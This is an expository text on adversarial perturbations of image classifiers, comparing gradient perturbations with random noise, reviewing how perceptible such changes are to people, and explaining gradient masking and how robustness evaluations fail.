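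Once the L2 lengths match, the shape of the noise distribution should matter little, because the change in the margin is a sum of many small contributions. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) found indirect evidence for this in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*. They added different kinds of noise to adversarial examples to see whether the correct label would return, and found that the noise's L2 size mattered much more than whether it was Gaussian or uniform.

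### Shuffling the gradient perturbation

Another useful check is to shuffle the entries of the gradient perturbation into random positions. The shuffled pattern contains the same numbers, so it has the same L1, L2 and L∞ norms before clipping, but it no longer lines up with the gradient. If the shuffled pattern leaves the margin almost unchanged, neither the size of the perturbation nor its mix of large and small values can explain the gradient perturbation's effect.

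In the four-pixel example, there are six ways to arrange the sign step's two increases and two decreases, and only the original arrangement flips the label. A real image has so many possible arrangements that shuffling the changes has practically no chance of realigning them with the gradient.

Shuffling has two weaknesses as a test. If the original perturbation makes the picture slightly brighter overall, so does the shuffled one, and a classifier that responds to brightness may react to both. Shuffling also breaks up any stripes or patches, so it can't rule out that the network responds to such patterns wherever they appear. Mirroring the perturbation left to right keeps these patterns but moves them, and it also preserves all the norms.

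### What zero flips proves

If none of 1,000 random patterns flips the label, the true flip rate could still be above zero. Suppose the rate is p. The chance of seeing no flips in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n random noise draws flips the classifier's output, the 95% upper confidence bound on the flip rate is about 3/n. That is 0.30% for n = 1,000 and 3.0% for n = 100. One flip in 1,000 draws raises the bound to about 0.47%.

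The bound applies only to what the experimenter sampled. A thousand noise draws on one photograph give a bound on the flip rate for that photograph. One draw on each of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs gives a bound on the average rate for photographs of that kind, but a few of them could have much higher rates. Ten draws on each of 100 photographs are not equivalent to 1,000 independent trials, because the ten draws on each photograph share the same margin.

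Zero flips in 1,000 random draws is good evidence that the direction of a successful gradient perturbation matters. If direction didn't matter, the gradient perturbation would be like one more random draw, with a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the most damaging of them all.

Seeing no flips is only weak evidence about how far away the boundary is. Suppose an experimenter adds random-sign noise of 8 grey levels (0.0314 on a 0-to-1 scale) to an image with 150,528 values and sees no flips in 1,000 draws. This rules out only flip rates above about 0.3%. A flat boundary with that flip rate is 2.75 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.0314 × 2.75, or 0.086, while the noise itself is 12.2 long. The experimenter can therefore rule out only a flat boundary closer than about 1/141 of the noise's length. A perturbation that changes each value by less than a tenth of a grey level might still flip the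 label.

### The comparison in 2013

Szegedy and colleagues included a noise comparison in their original paper. They found the smallest perturbations they could for several small networks trained on MNIST digits, then applied each network's perturbations to that network and to the others. The table shows the error rates of two networks, one with 100 units in each of its two hidden layers and one with 200. The sizes are root-mean-square changes in pixel value, and multiplying them by 28 gives the L2 norm.

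| Change to the images | Size | Errors, 100-unit network | Errors, 200-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations for the 100-unit network | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% |
| Perturbations for the 200-unit network | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 5% | 4.3% |

The weaker Gaussian noise was more than 1.5 times as large as either network's own perturbations but caused no errors. Perturbations computed for one network caused errors in the other even though they were smaller than this noise, so part of the direction that causes errors carries over from one network to another. With noise of size 1, the digits were hardly readable, yet 51% still got the correct label.

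The same experiment shows why ordinary errors need to be excluded. One linear classifier had an error rate of 10.1% under the weaker noise, but it already got 10% of the undisturbed training images wrong.

### Noise up to ten times as long

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made a much larger comparison, using CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), a German traffic sign dataset, and ImageNet. For the first three, they trained a separate small network for each pair of classes they tested, such as aeroplanes and cats. For ImageNet, they tested two ready-made networks from the mid-2010s, VGG19 and ResNet-50, on 20,480 photographs.

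For each correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss once and normalised it to an L2 length of 1. They tried 256 evenly spaced lengths between 0 and 5 along that direction and recorded the shortest one that flipped the label. They tested random noise only on the images whose label this flipped. They sampled 2,000 noise patterns uniformly from a ball, where in high dimensions nearly all points lie close to the surface. They scaled the patterns to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the successful gradient perturbation, and counted an image as flipped if any of the 2,000 patterns flipped it.

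The table gives the results for test images. For the first three collections, each figure is the median over several two-class networks. The noise columns include only images whose predicted class had changed under the gradient direction.

| Images | Flipped by gradient direction | Noise, 2 × as long | Noise, 5 × as long | Noise, 10 × as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
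| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | near 0 | near 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | near 0 | near 0 | 1.4% |

Random noise of equal length changed almost no classifications. Across all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the share of test images flipped by any of the 2,000 noise patterns never exceeded 0.26%. Sutton and colleagues say that noise five times as long typically caused fewer than 5% of the images to be misclassified. This is true for CIFAR-10, where the share ranged from 0.1% to 16.6% and was below 5% for 35 of the 45 networks, but not for Fashion-MNIST.

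These percentages make the noise look more powerful than it is, because an image counted as a success if just one of 2,000 noise patterns flipped its label. At ten times the length, 83 of the 2,000 patterns (4.15%) flipped the label of one cat image, and only 4 flipped the label of an aeroplane image. The programs also clipped the images only for display, so the networks received the noise at full strength, even where it pushed pixel values outside the valid range.

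### Why so many flips at ten times the length?

Sutton and colleagues proved a limit on how often noise can cross a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance a and the noise comes evenly from a ball of radius b, with b at least as large as a, the share of patterns that cross it is at most

½ · (1 − a²/b²)^(d/2)

For CIFAR-10, d/2 is 1,536. With noise five times as long as the distance, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. At ten times the distance, it is about 1 in 10 million, so 2,000 draws per image should flip the label of at most about one image in 5,000, but with the actual networks the labels of around 40% of images flipped.

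The most likely reason is that the recorded lengths overestimated the distance to the boundary. A search along a single gradient direction often misses the nearest part of the boundary by a wide margin. With d = 3,072, 2,000 random patterns have an even chance of producing at least one flip when the noise is about 16 times as long as the true distance. Noise at ten times the recorded length would be that long if the search had overestimated the distance by a factor of 1.6. A boundary that bends towards the image would also produce extra flips.

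The search tried lengths about 0.02 apart, which may explain some of the rest, because it overstated the distance for any image much closer to the boundary than 0.02. One traffic-sign network had unusually short perturbations, averaging about 0.25, and noise of equal length flipped 1.8% of its test images. A better search would have found shorter perturbations, and the comparison would have used shorter noise, so the gap between gradient and noise is probably larger than the table shows.

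### How a classifier can be accurate and still have a nearby boundary

Sutton and colleagues also wanted to explain how almost every image could be near a boundary while the classifier remained accurate and random noise harmless. In their simplest model, each of two classes occupies a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The centres are 2a apart, and the classifier's boundary is flat and halfway between them.

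If a = 0.05, the balls overlap almost completely, and in three dimensions the classifier would do little better than guessing. In 10,000 dimensions it is nearly always right, because a random point in a ball usually lies within about 1/√d, or 0.01, of the centre along any given direction. Most points are therefore on the correct side of the boundary, between 0.04 and 0.06 from it.

A push of 0.06 straight towards the boundary flips most of these points, but random noise of length 0.1 usually moves them only about 0.001 towards or away from it. If the points fill the balls evenly, the theorem for this case limits the flip rate from random noise to about 1 in 31,000. Sutton and colleagues extended the result to other distributions and to boundaries that bend only a limited amount.

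The outcome changes if there is no gap between the classes. The second model cuts a ball in half and assigns each half to one class. When the dimension d is large, points typically lie about 1/√d from the boundary, and noise of length 1 typically moves them about that far towards or away from it. The noise moves a point towards the boundary half the time, and half of those moves cross it, so one label in four flips however large d becomes. Noise a tenth as long flips about 3% of labels.

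Sutton and colleagues conclude that even a small gap between the data and the boundary can keep random tests from revealing a classifier's weakness, and that finding it with noise would take a number of draws that grows exponentially with d. This is correct if the noise's length is a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary, but the experimenter can also use much longer noise.

### Estimating the distance from errors in noise

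Random noise of equal size rarely flips the label, so the experimenter can instead raise the noise level σ until, say, 1% of the patterns flip it. By the formula given earlier, the distance to a flat boundary is then σz, with z = 2.33 for a flip rate of 1%. Ford and colleagues use this formula to connect a classifier's errors on noisy images with adversarial examples.

With σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.23 for an image of any size, but the noise has length 38.8 on an image with 150,528 values. This noise changes a typical pixel value by about 25 grey levels and is plainly visible. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the same image, would alter each value by about 0.15 grey levels.

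A thousand draws are enough for a rough estimate. If 10 of them flip the label, the 95% interval for the flip rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the distance to the boundary is between 0.21 and 0.26. The method needs no gradient, but it works only if the boundary is nearly flat as far out as the noise reaches.

Ford and colleagues checked individual images as well as averages. For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.04 produced the label "frog" in 0.21% of trials. From that rate, the formula gives a distance of 0.115 to the nearest image labeled "frog", although the paper prints 0.081. A gradient search found one at 0.159, so the estimate was of the right order of magnitude but not precise.

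They also measured the distance from noisy images to the nearest error. For a given error rate in noise, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits the median distance, whatever the shape of the boundary. For each test image, they made 1,000 noisy copies and ran 200 steps of PGD from each. In all five networks they examined, the median distance was close to this limit, so it could not have been much larger unless the networks made fewer errors in noise.

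Ford and colleagues argue from this that adversarial examples should not be surprising. A network that makes some errors in heavy noise would have errors very near the clean image even if its boundary were flat, so these nearby errors don't require strange pockets in the boundary. The argument explains the distance to the nearest error, given the errors in noise, but not why the network makes those errors.

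Mądry's MNIST network, trained to resist small perturbations, is one clear exception. It withstood them much better than an ordinary network but was no better in Gaussian noise. An estimate based on noise would be misleading here because it assumes a flat boundary, which this network doesn't have. Ford and colleagues still recommend the noise test as a check on new defences. They tested several published defences that had only made the gradient less useful for finding errors, and none improved accuracy in noise.

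### When random noise does flip labels

Random noise flips labels when its norm is much larger than the image's distance to the decision boundary, so clearly visible noise may sometimes change the label.

Random noise can also change the classifier's output on images very close to the decision boundary. Adversarial examples are often this close, because a search for the smallest perturbation stops just past the boundary. Dziedzic and Krishnan used PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack to make such examples, reducing accuracy to zero. Adding a suitable amount of noise before classification brought accuracy back to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Perturbations that went further past the boundary defeated this defence.

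That result conflicts with Sutton and colleagues' remark that random noise is very unlikely to restore the correct label of an adversarial example. Their model supports this only for examples some distance past the boundary. It also can't explain a recovery rate of 85%, since noise would return a point right on a flat boundary to the correct side only half the time. The regions with the wrong label must curve away from many of these examples.

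Random noise is more effective on images with fewer pixel values. If the boundary is flat, a quarter of random patterns would flip the label of a 4 × 4 grey image when they are 6 times as long as the shortest perturbation that flips it. For a colour photograph of the usual size, they would have to be 575 times as long.

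## Checking that the change cannot be seen

A perturbation that flips the label when random noise of the same norm does not may still be easy to see. The norm depends only on the changes to the pixel values, not on the image itself. A speckle of 8 grey levels stands out against a clear sky but disappears in gravel or fur, though its norm is the same. Zhang and colleagues criticize the sign step for changing every pixel value by the same amount, because people are much more sensitive to differences in areas of low variance, such as a plain background. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* adds that a small ε can also look larger in dark regions.

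*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) uses a map of the picture's entropy, a measure of how busy each area is, to guide where the changes go. It also warns that attacks on robust networks tend to leave visible artefacts, so the claim that a change is imperceptible is often untested.

### What the usual measures of similarity measure

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 20 · log₁₀(255/RMS) decibels, where RMS is the root-mean-square change in grey levels. If every pixel value changes by exactly ε, the RMS is ε. PSNR depends only on the L2 norm and the number of pixel values, so two changes with the same L2 norm in images of the same size have the same PSNR, even if one is easier to see.

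Structural similarity (SSIM) takes the surroundings into account. It compares two images in small windows, checks how well brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark agree in each, and averages the results. Identical images score 1. Random noise of ±ε hardly changes the average brightness of a window, and the formula then reduces to about

SSIM ≈ (2σ² + C) / (2σ² + ε² + C)

where σ is the standard deviation of the original pixel values in the window and C is a constant, usually 58.5 for 8-bit images. The table gives both measures for a perfectly flat sky (σ = 0) and a strong texture (σ = 40).

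| Change to every pixel value | PSNR | SSIM, flat sky | SSIM, texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 48 dB | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2 grey levels | 42 dB | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 4 grey levels | 36 dB | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 8 grey levels | 30 dB | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 16 grey levels | 24 dB | 0.19 | 0.93 |

Papers often call a perturbation invisible if it passes a fixed threshold, but the threshold varies. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* requires a PSNR above 40 dB and an SSIM above 0.985, whereas *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting under multi-view inconsistency* requires only 30 dB. The looser rule allows changes about three times as large, and a change of ±8 grey levels at every pixel just passes it. An image can also have a high PSNR despite a few very large changes. The perturbations in the Gaussian Splatting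 paper averaged 36.7 dB, yet the largest change in an image averaged 0.187, or 48 grey levels.

SSIM can also be badly wrong. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports an SSIM of only 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly shifted and rotated copy. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, and a portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face. Adding uniform noise to the same two originals gave lower scores, 0.77 and 0.87, though the subject had not changed.

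Learned perceptual distances are meant to do better by comparing a neural network's hidden-layer responses to the two images, often with weights fitted to human ratings. But a network can respond very differently to two images that look alike, which is why adversarial examples exist, and it can also respond similarly to images that look different, so these distances can be wrong in either direction.

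### Small norms that change what people see

Researchers already knew that two images can look alike but be far apart in norm. For example, the rotated horse differs from the original by an L2 norm of at least 15.8, and the maximum for an image of that size is 55.4. Sharif and colleagues tested whether images separated by a small norm always look alike. They asked 399 people online to name what was in each of 25 images, choosing from ten answers. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to mislead only a network, and the last saw images altered by a similar distance to mislead people as well.

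The table gives the share of correct answers. L0 is the number of pixels changed.

| Images and distance | Unaltered | Aimed at the network | Aimed at people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0, just under 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the digit pictures by hand, and a few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another. For the photographs, a program steered the search towards low structural similarity.

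The result is convincing for these budgets, but the budgets are large. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 norm of 6 is a root-mean-square change of about 28 grey levels, and an L∞ norm of 0.1 allows each colour value to change by up to about 25. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. They also measured whether people could still name the object, which is a much easier test to pass than invisibility. They conclude from the 89% in the second row that 6 is a reasonable bound for L2 attacks, but a change of 28 grey levels would almost certainly be visible beside the original.

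### How to ask people

To test invisibility, the experimenter has to find out whether people can tell the altered image from the original. The answer to "Do you see any noise?" depends on caution as well as eyesight, since one person says yes at the slightest doubt and another waits until the noise is obvious. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* used this kind of question. A single doctor, who did not know which images had been attacked, judged three image tiles at 50 strengths of PGD noise. A fitted curve gave the detection threshold, which therefore reflects only that doctor's eyesight and caution.

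A forced choice avoids the problem. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017), participants saw the original and the distorted image one after the other in random order, for one second each with a half-second blank between them. They had to say which looked more distorted, so someone who saw no difference would be right half the time. Over 120 trials per distortion, a program adjusted the strength of the distortion according to the answers. The threshold was the strength at which a participant was right 75% of the time.

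If someone sees the change in a share q of the trials and guesses in the others, the share of correct answers is q + (1 − q)/2. A score of 75% therefore means seeing the change half the time. A score of 50 correct answers out of 100 is weak support for a claim of invisibility, because the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%, and people might still see the change in as many as one trial in five. Lowering that limit to one in 25 takes about 2,400 answers.

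Viewing conditions matter as much as the question participants are asked. People miss much larger changes when they glance at an image for a fraction of a second than when they can compare two images side by side without a time limit. A flicker test is stricter still, because the screen alternates between the two images in the same place and any visible difference appears as a blink. Anyone who claims that a change cannot be seen should use one of the strict methods, on a good screen, and without letting the browser rescale the image, since rescaling can blur the pattern away. Online studies also need catch trials, which have an obvious answer, to identify participants who click at random.

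### At what size people notice

Few studies have measured how often people detect gradient perturbations, and most used looser tests than this one. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports that people almost always missed minimal perturbations but noticed stronger ones "at a semi-consistent rate". The budget for the stronger ones is printed as "ε = 4.8", probably a misprint for 4 and 8 grey levels.

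In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 pairs of images side by side and rated the difference as imperceptible (1), perceptible but not annoying (2), or annoying (3). The average rating was below 2 for budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, and above 2.5 for 16 and 32. A change with an average below 2 could still be visible, since a score of 1.5 could come from half the participants seeing it every time. For averages above 2.5, more than half of the ratings must have been "annoying".

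*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) showed crowdsourced workers one face image at a time, asked whether it had been altered, and took the majority answer of 11 people for each image. The majority was right for 47% of the images when the attack's strength was set to 10, and for 68% when it was set to 25. Workers could also answer that they could not tell, so the score for pure guessing isn't 50%, and with only 100 images per setting, each figure is uncertain by about 10 points. The attack fooled the face recogniser 76% of the time at strength 10 and every time at strength 25.

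Changes of 1 or 2 grey levels seem to pass unnoticed in most photographs, while people often notice changes of 8 and nearly always notice changes of 16. The common budget of 8/255 is a convention for comparing networks, and staying within it doesn't guarantee that the altered images look untouched.

### Distortions that models expect people to see or miss

Two image changes with the same norm can differ in visibility because they have different directions, just as they can differ in their effect on a classifier. Berardino and colleagues used this to test how closely a model's sensitivity matches human vision. For a given image, they computed two perturbations of equal norm, one that changes the model's internal response most and one that changes it least. If the model resembled human vision, people would notice the first perturbation at a much smaller size than the second.

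The calculation again uses the Jacobian J, but with one row for each internal response instead of each logit. If the responses carry equal, independent Gaussian noise, JᵀJ gives the Fisher information, which measures how well an observer could tell the image from a slightly altered copy. The eigenvectors of JᵀJ are the right singular vectors of J. The predicted detection threshold for an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is proportional to 1/√λ, so a distortion with a hundred times the eigenvalue should be visible at a tenth of the strength.

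JᵀJ is too large to store, with 150,528 rows for a colour image of the usual size, but a program can multiply it by a vector without constructing it. Berardino and colleagues started from white noise, multiplied it by JᵀJ, rescaled the result to length 1 and repeated these steps until the vector stopped changing. This gives the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. To find the one with the smallest, they subtracted the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of the matrix and ran the same loop.

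They measured human thresholds for both distortions on six photographs. Ten participants viewed distortions from the layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, and 19 viewed distortions from models fitted to human ratings of image quality. A model's score was the average log ratio of the two thresholds.

The early layers of VGG16 predicted human sensitivity to image distortions better than the deeper layers did. The distortions that deeper layers predicted would be most noticeable were easier for people to see than those from early layers, but so were most of the distortions they predicted would be least noticeable. A gradient perturbation is computed from the output of such a network, where this mismatch is large.

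A learned perceptual distance can match human ratings of common kinds of damage, such as blur and compression, and still fail on a pattern that a search has chosen. Three models were fitted to human ratings and then tested on ratings they had not been fitted to. A general network with 436,908 parameters reached a correlation of 0.86, a weighted version of VGG16 reached 0.84, and a model of early visual processing with only 12 parameters reached 0.82. In the distortion test, the 12-parameter model did much better than both networks, which also did somewhat worse than the early layers of the unfitted VGG16.

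The test uses only two directions per image. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that it can't distinguish two models whose extreme distortions are similar, even if the models differ greatly on the distortions in between.

### Do these perturbations affect people?

Two studies from Google found that an invisible perturbation can still have a small effect on people.

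*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* tested 38 people with perturbations of 32 grey levels, deliberately large enough to notice. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues computed them on ten networks at once, each with an added input layer that imitated the eye's blur. Participants saw an image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of a high-contrast pattern, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. The experimenters also used a control similar to the mirroring check, turning the perturbation upside down before adding it. This changed the labels of two separate test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright perturbations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time.

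People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" by 40 grey levels, and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the targeted class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the error rate in the brief test rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval). Their participant numbers exactly match those of the earlier study, so this is probably the same data and not an independent confirmation. They also ran a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, in which errors were still slightly more frequent (13.5% against 8.9%). They concede that such a large perturbation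 may simply have covered up important parts of the animal.

Their other experiments used perturbations of only 2 to 16 grey levels and gave participants unlimited time. In each experiment, about 390 people saw pairs of images made from the same photograph with different perturbations and were asked which looked more like, for example, a cat.

| The two perturbations | Choices in line with the network, above 50% |
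|---|---|
| Towards the true class, and away from it | 3 to 5 points |
| Towards a wrong class, and the same pattern mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| Towards one wrong class, and towards another | 5 to 7 points |

The ranges are 95% intervals over all budgets. The last experiment is the hardest to explain away, because participants saw the same images but changed their choice when the question changed. If they had just picked the less damaged picture, their choice would have stayed the same.

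With a perturbation of 2 grey levels, people in that experiment chose in line with it 52% of the time, and a network that had not been used to compute it did so 85.3% of the time. If we treat the choices it did not determine as coin tosses, the perturbation determined about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's.

These changes affect people, but do not fool them the way they fool networks. Participants made few errors when naming a single image, even with changes of 16 grey levels. The bias appears only when the photograph's content does not determine the answer.

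The 52% also suggests that a change of up to 2 grey levels isn't always below the limit of human vision, because a bias can't arise unless the visual system registers some difference between the two images. The difference was easier to detect in these pairs because each image had its own perturbation, so the two could differ by up to 4 grey levels.

Earlier work disagreed about how far people share a network's errors. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate the label a network gives to an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found the agreement weak and close to chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. Many of the images tested were synthetic patterns or plainly altered pictures, so these results provide little evidence about faint perturbations of photographs.

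Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, fitted a network to the responses of 21 recording sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object vision. They used the network's gradients to compute image perturbations for the real neurons, refitting the network to each day's recordings over six days. These perturbations changed the neurons' responses far more than Gaussian noise of the same L2 norm, even at a norm of 1, which the researchers describe as barely noticeable to people. Spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, a norm of 1 changes each value by 0.66 grey levels. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in networks trained on perturbed images.

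### What survives in the file

The person and the network should receive the same picture, but an ordinary screen can't show changes smaller than one grey level. The pose study therefore left out perturbation budgets below that size.

If the original pixel values are whole grey levels, rounding deletes every change below half a level and enlarges a change of 0.6 to a full level. A sign step of 0.4 levels therefore disappears completely, but an L2 step can keep much of its effect on the classifier's score. Suppose the classifier is linear and the step's entries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 grey levels. Rounding deletes 79% of the changes, but the rest are at the most sensitive positions and most of them grow, so the step keeps about 91% of its effect. With a standard deviation of 0.2 levels it keeps 18%, and with 0.1 practically nothing.

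Clipping also changes the norm, as the comparison with noise showed. Elsayed and colleagues avoided clipping by first rescaling the original pixel values to between 40 and 215, which left room for changes of up to 40 levels. This rescaling reduces the picture's contrast by almost a third, so the unperturbed images need to be rescaled too, as they were in that experiment.

JPEG compression does more damage. It describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each to a multiple of a fixed step. In the standard table for brightness at quality 50, the steps range from 10 to 121 grey levels and are large for most of the fine patterns. Random-sign noise of ±8 levels gives each pattern a typical strength of 8. In a smooth area, nearly every pattern with a step of 40 or more rounds to zero, which removes most of the noise. At quality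 95, the steps are about a tenth as large, and much of the noise survives. If the final image has to be a JPEG, viewers in the human test should compare it with an original compressed in the same way.

Printing adds blur, colour shifts and uneven light. Elsayed and colleagues cite work in which some adversarial examples still fooled a network after someone photographed them, but say the panda's perturbation has only limited power after geometric changes. Perturbations built to survive many viewpoints tend to contain shapes people can recognise, such as parts of a toaster, so they are no longer hidden.

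### Patterns that software can find

Anyone who has the original file can find the perturbation by subtracting one image from the other. Without the original, software can still look for statistical traces. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) describes a test that divides an image's gradient energy by the sum of its squared pixel values. "Gradient" here means the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not a network's input gradient. A natural photograph has most of this energy at the edges of objects, while a sign step adds it everywhere.

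Corbino tested the detector on a photograph of peppers, using the small classifier SqueezeNet and a budget of 16 grey levels. FGSM changed the label from "bell pepper" to "doormat" and raised the ratio to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its original value, depending on the accuracy of the difference formula. Twenty steps of PGD changed the label to "maraca" and roughly doubled the ratio. A smooth wave with the same maximum change left the ratio within 1% of its original value.

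One picture can't establish a false-alarm rate. A clean photograph of gravel may well have a higher ratio than an attacked photograph of the sky, and the detector has to use one threshold for both. The budget is also well above the largest change people would miss. For a perturbation unrelated to the picture, the added energy grows with ε², so an increase to 4.1 times at 16 grey levels becomes an increase of only about 5% at 2. Differences between ordinary photographs would easily hide that.

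The smooth wave shows that the detector responds to fine detail, and random-sign noise has as much fine detail as an FGSM step. Harmless noise would therefore probably raise the ratio about as far, so a high ratio is evidence of added noise, not of an attack. Corbino also concedes that an attacker who knows about the detector could keep the ratio close to its clean value by accepting a lower success rate or using a larger budget.

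## When the gradient is missing or misleading

A gradient search that finds no label flip does not prove that the classifier is robust. There may still be a perturbation within the budget that flips the label but that the gradient did not lead to. This is called gradient masking, and researchers have repeatedly mistaken it for robustness. They then published a robust accuracy (the share of test images still classified correctly after the strongest attacks tried) that a better search later lowered.

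### How a gradient becomes useless

The simplest cause is an operation in the classifier that has no useful derivative. Suppose the four-pixel classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −3) first rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. The image (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1) still scores 0.3, but rounding removes any tiny change to a pixel value, so the gradient is zero and the search can't move. If we ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, we get the weights, and a sign step of 0.06 gives (0.44, 0.66, 0.34, 0.16). The classifier rounds this to (0.4, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2), the score drops to −0.35 and the label flips. Rounding raises the step needed to change the label only from 0.046 to 0.05, so it adds almost no robustness, even though a plain gradient search would find no way to fool the classifier.

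Randomness in the classifier also makes the gradient less reliable. If the classifier resizes the image or switches off units at random, the gradient from one run is for a different version of the classifier than the next run uses. Very deep computations are a problem too, because the chain rule multiplies many slopes together and the product can shrink almost to zero or become extremely large.

As the one-step search showed, the cross-entropy gradient of a very confident network can round to zero. It becomes inaccurate well before that. The 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If the correct class leads a single competitor by 15 logits, 1 − p_y is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, and rounding can change it by up to 10%. The gradients of the two logits then no longer get equal weight, so the search direction is slightly wrong.

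In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reduce this error by rescaling the logits before computing the loss. They divide all the logits by the current margin, which they treat as a constant, and multiply them by a number t. The label stays the same, but the probabilities are no longer extreme. For two classes, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which is largest at t = 1.28. An earlier version of the method used t = 1, which gives 97% of that maximum, so for two classes most of the benefit must come from the rescaling itself rather than from the better value of t. Yu and colleagues report stronger attacks than with the cross-entropy, margin or DLR loss.

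Saturation can occur in networks without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to decide whether a bubble on a ballot paper was filled in. One image had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, so the second class had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The 32-bit floating-point format can store numbers that small only with reduced precision, and in this case both the probability and the whole gradient were rounded to zero. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 test images.

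Mahmood and colleagues then ran Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and with the margin. The table shows the remaining accuracy at four L∞ budgets measured in grey levels.

| Network and training images | Loss | 4 | 16 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, borderline marks included | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, borderline marks included | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
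| | Margin | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

The two ResNets show that a zero gradient isn't evidence for or against robustness. One had no robustness at 4 grey levels, while the other withstood the better search at 4 and nearly always at 16, even though the cross-entropy search had given no information about it.

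Gradients can also be masked without rounding or randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable networks, which have no gradient-breaking component such as JPEG compression.

### Signs that the search has failed

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list several warning signs. In each of them, a weaker search finds errors that a stronger one should have found too:

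- Random noise within the budget flips labels that the gradient search left unchanged. They suggest trying 100,000 or more noise patterns.
- One gradient step succeeds more often than many. The iterative search could have taken the same step, so it has probably become stuck.
- A very large budget does not bring accuracy down to zero. With an L∞ budget of 255 grey levels, the search may replace the image with any other picture, including one of a different class.
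- Accuracy stays the same or rises as the budget grows, although every perturbation allowed by the smaller budget is also allowed by the larger one.
- Perturbations computed on another model, or without any gradient, work better than those computed from the model's own gradient.

The ballot networks show two of these signs. Under the cross-entropy search, the first ResNet-20 kept 64.4% accuracy at 255 grey levels, and its accuracy was higher at 16 grey levels than at 4.

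A comparison between gradient search and random noise is fair only if both use the same images and the same norm, and both can use the whole budget. A single flipped label is then enough to show that the classifier's output can be changed for that image.

Masking can be present even when none of these signs appear, because every search tried may have missed the same errors. As a positive control, the experimenter can retrain the network's last layer so that every test image is certain to have a differently labelled image within the budget, then run the attack on this modified network. If the attack misses these planted errors, it is too weak to support a claim that the original network is robust.

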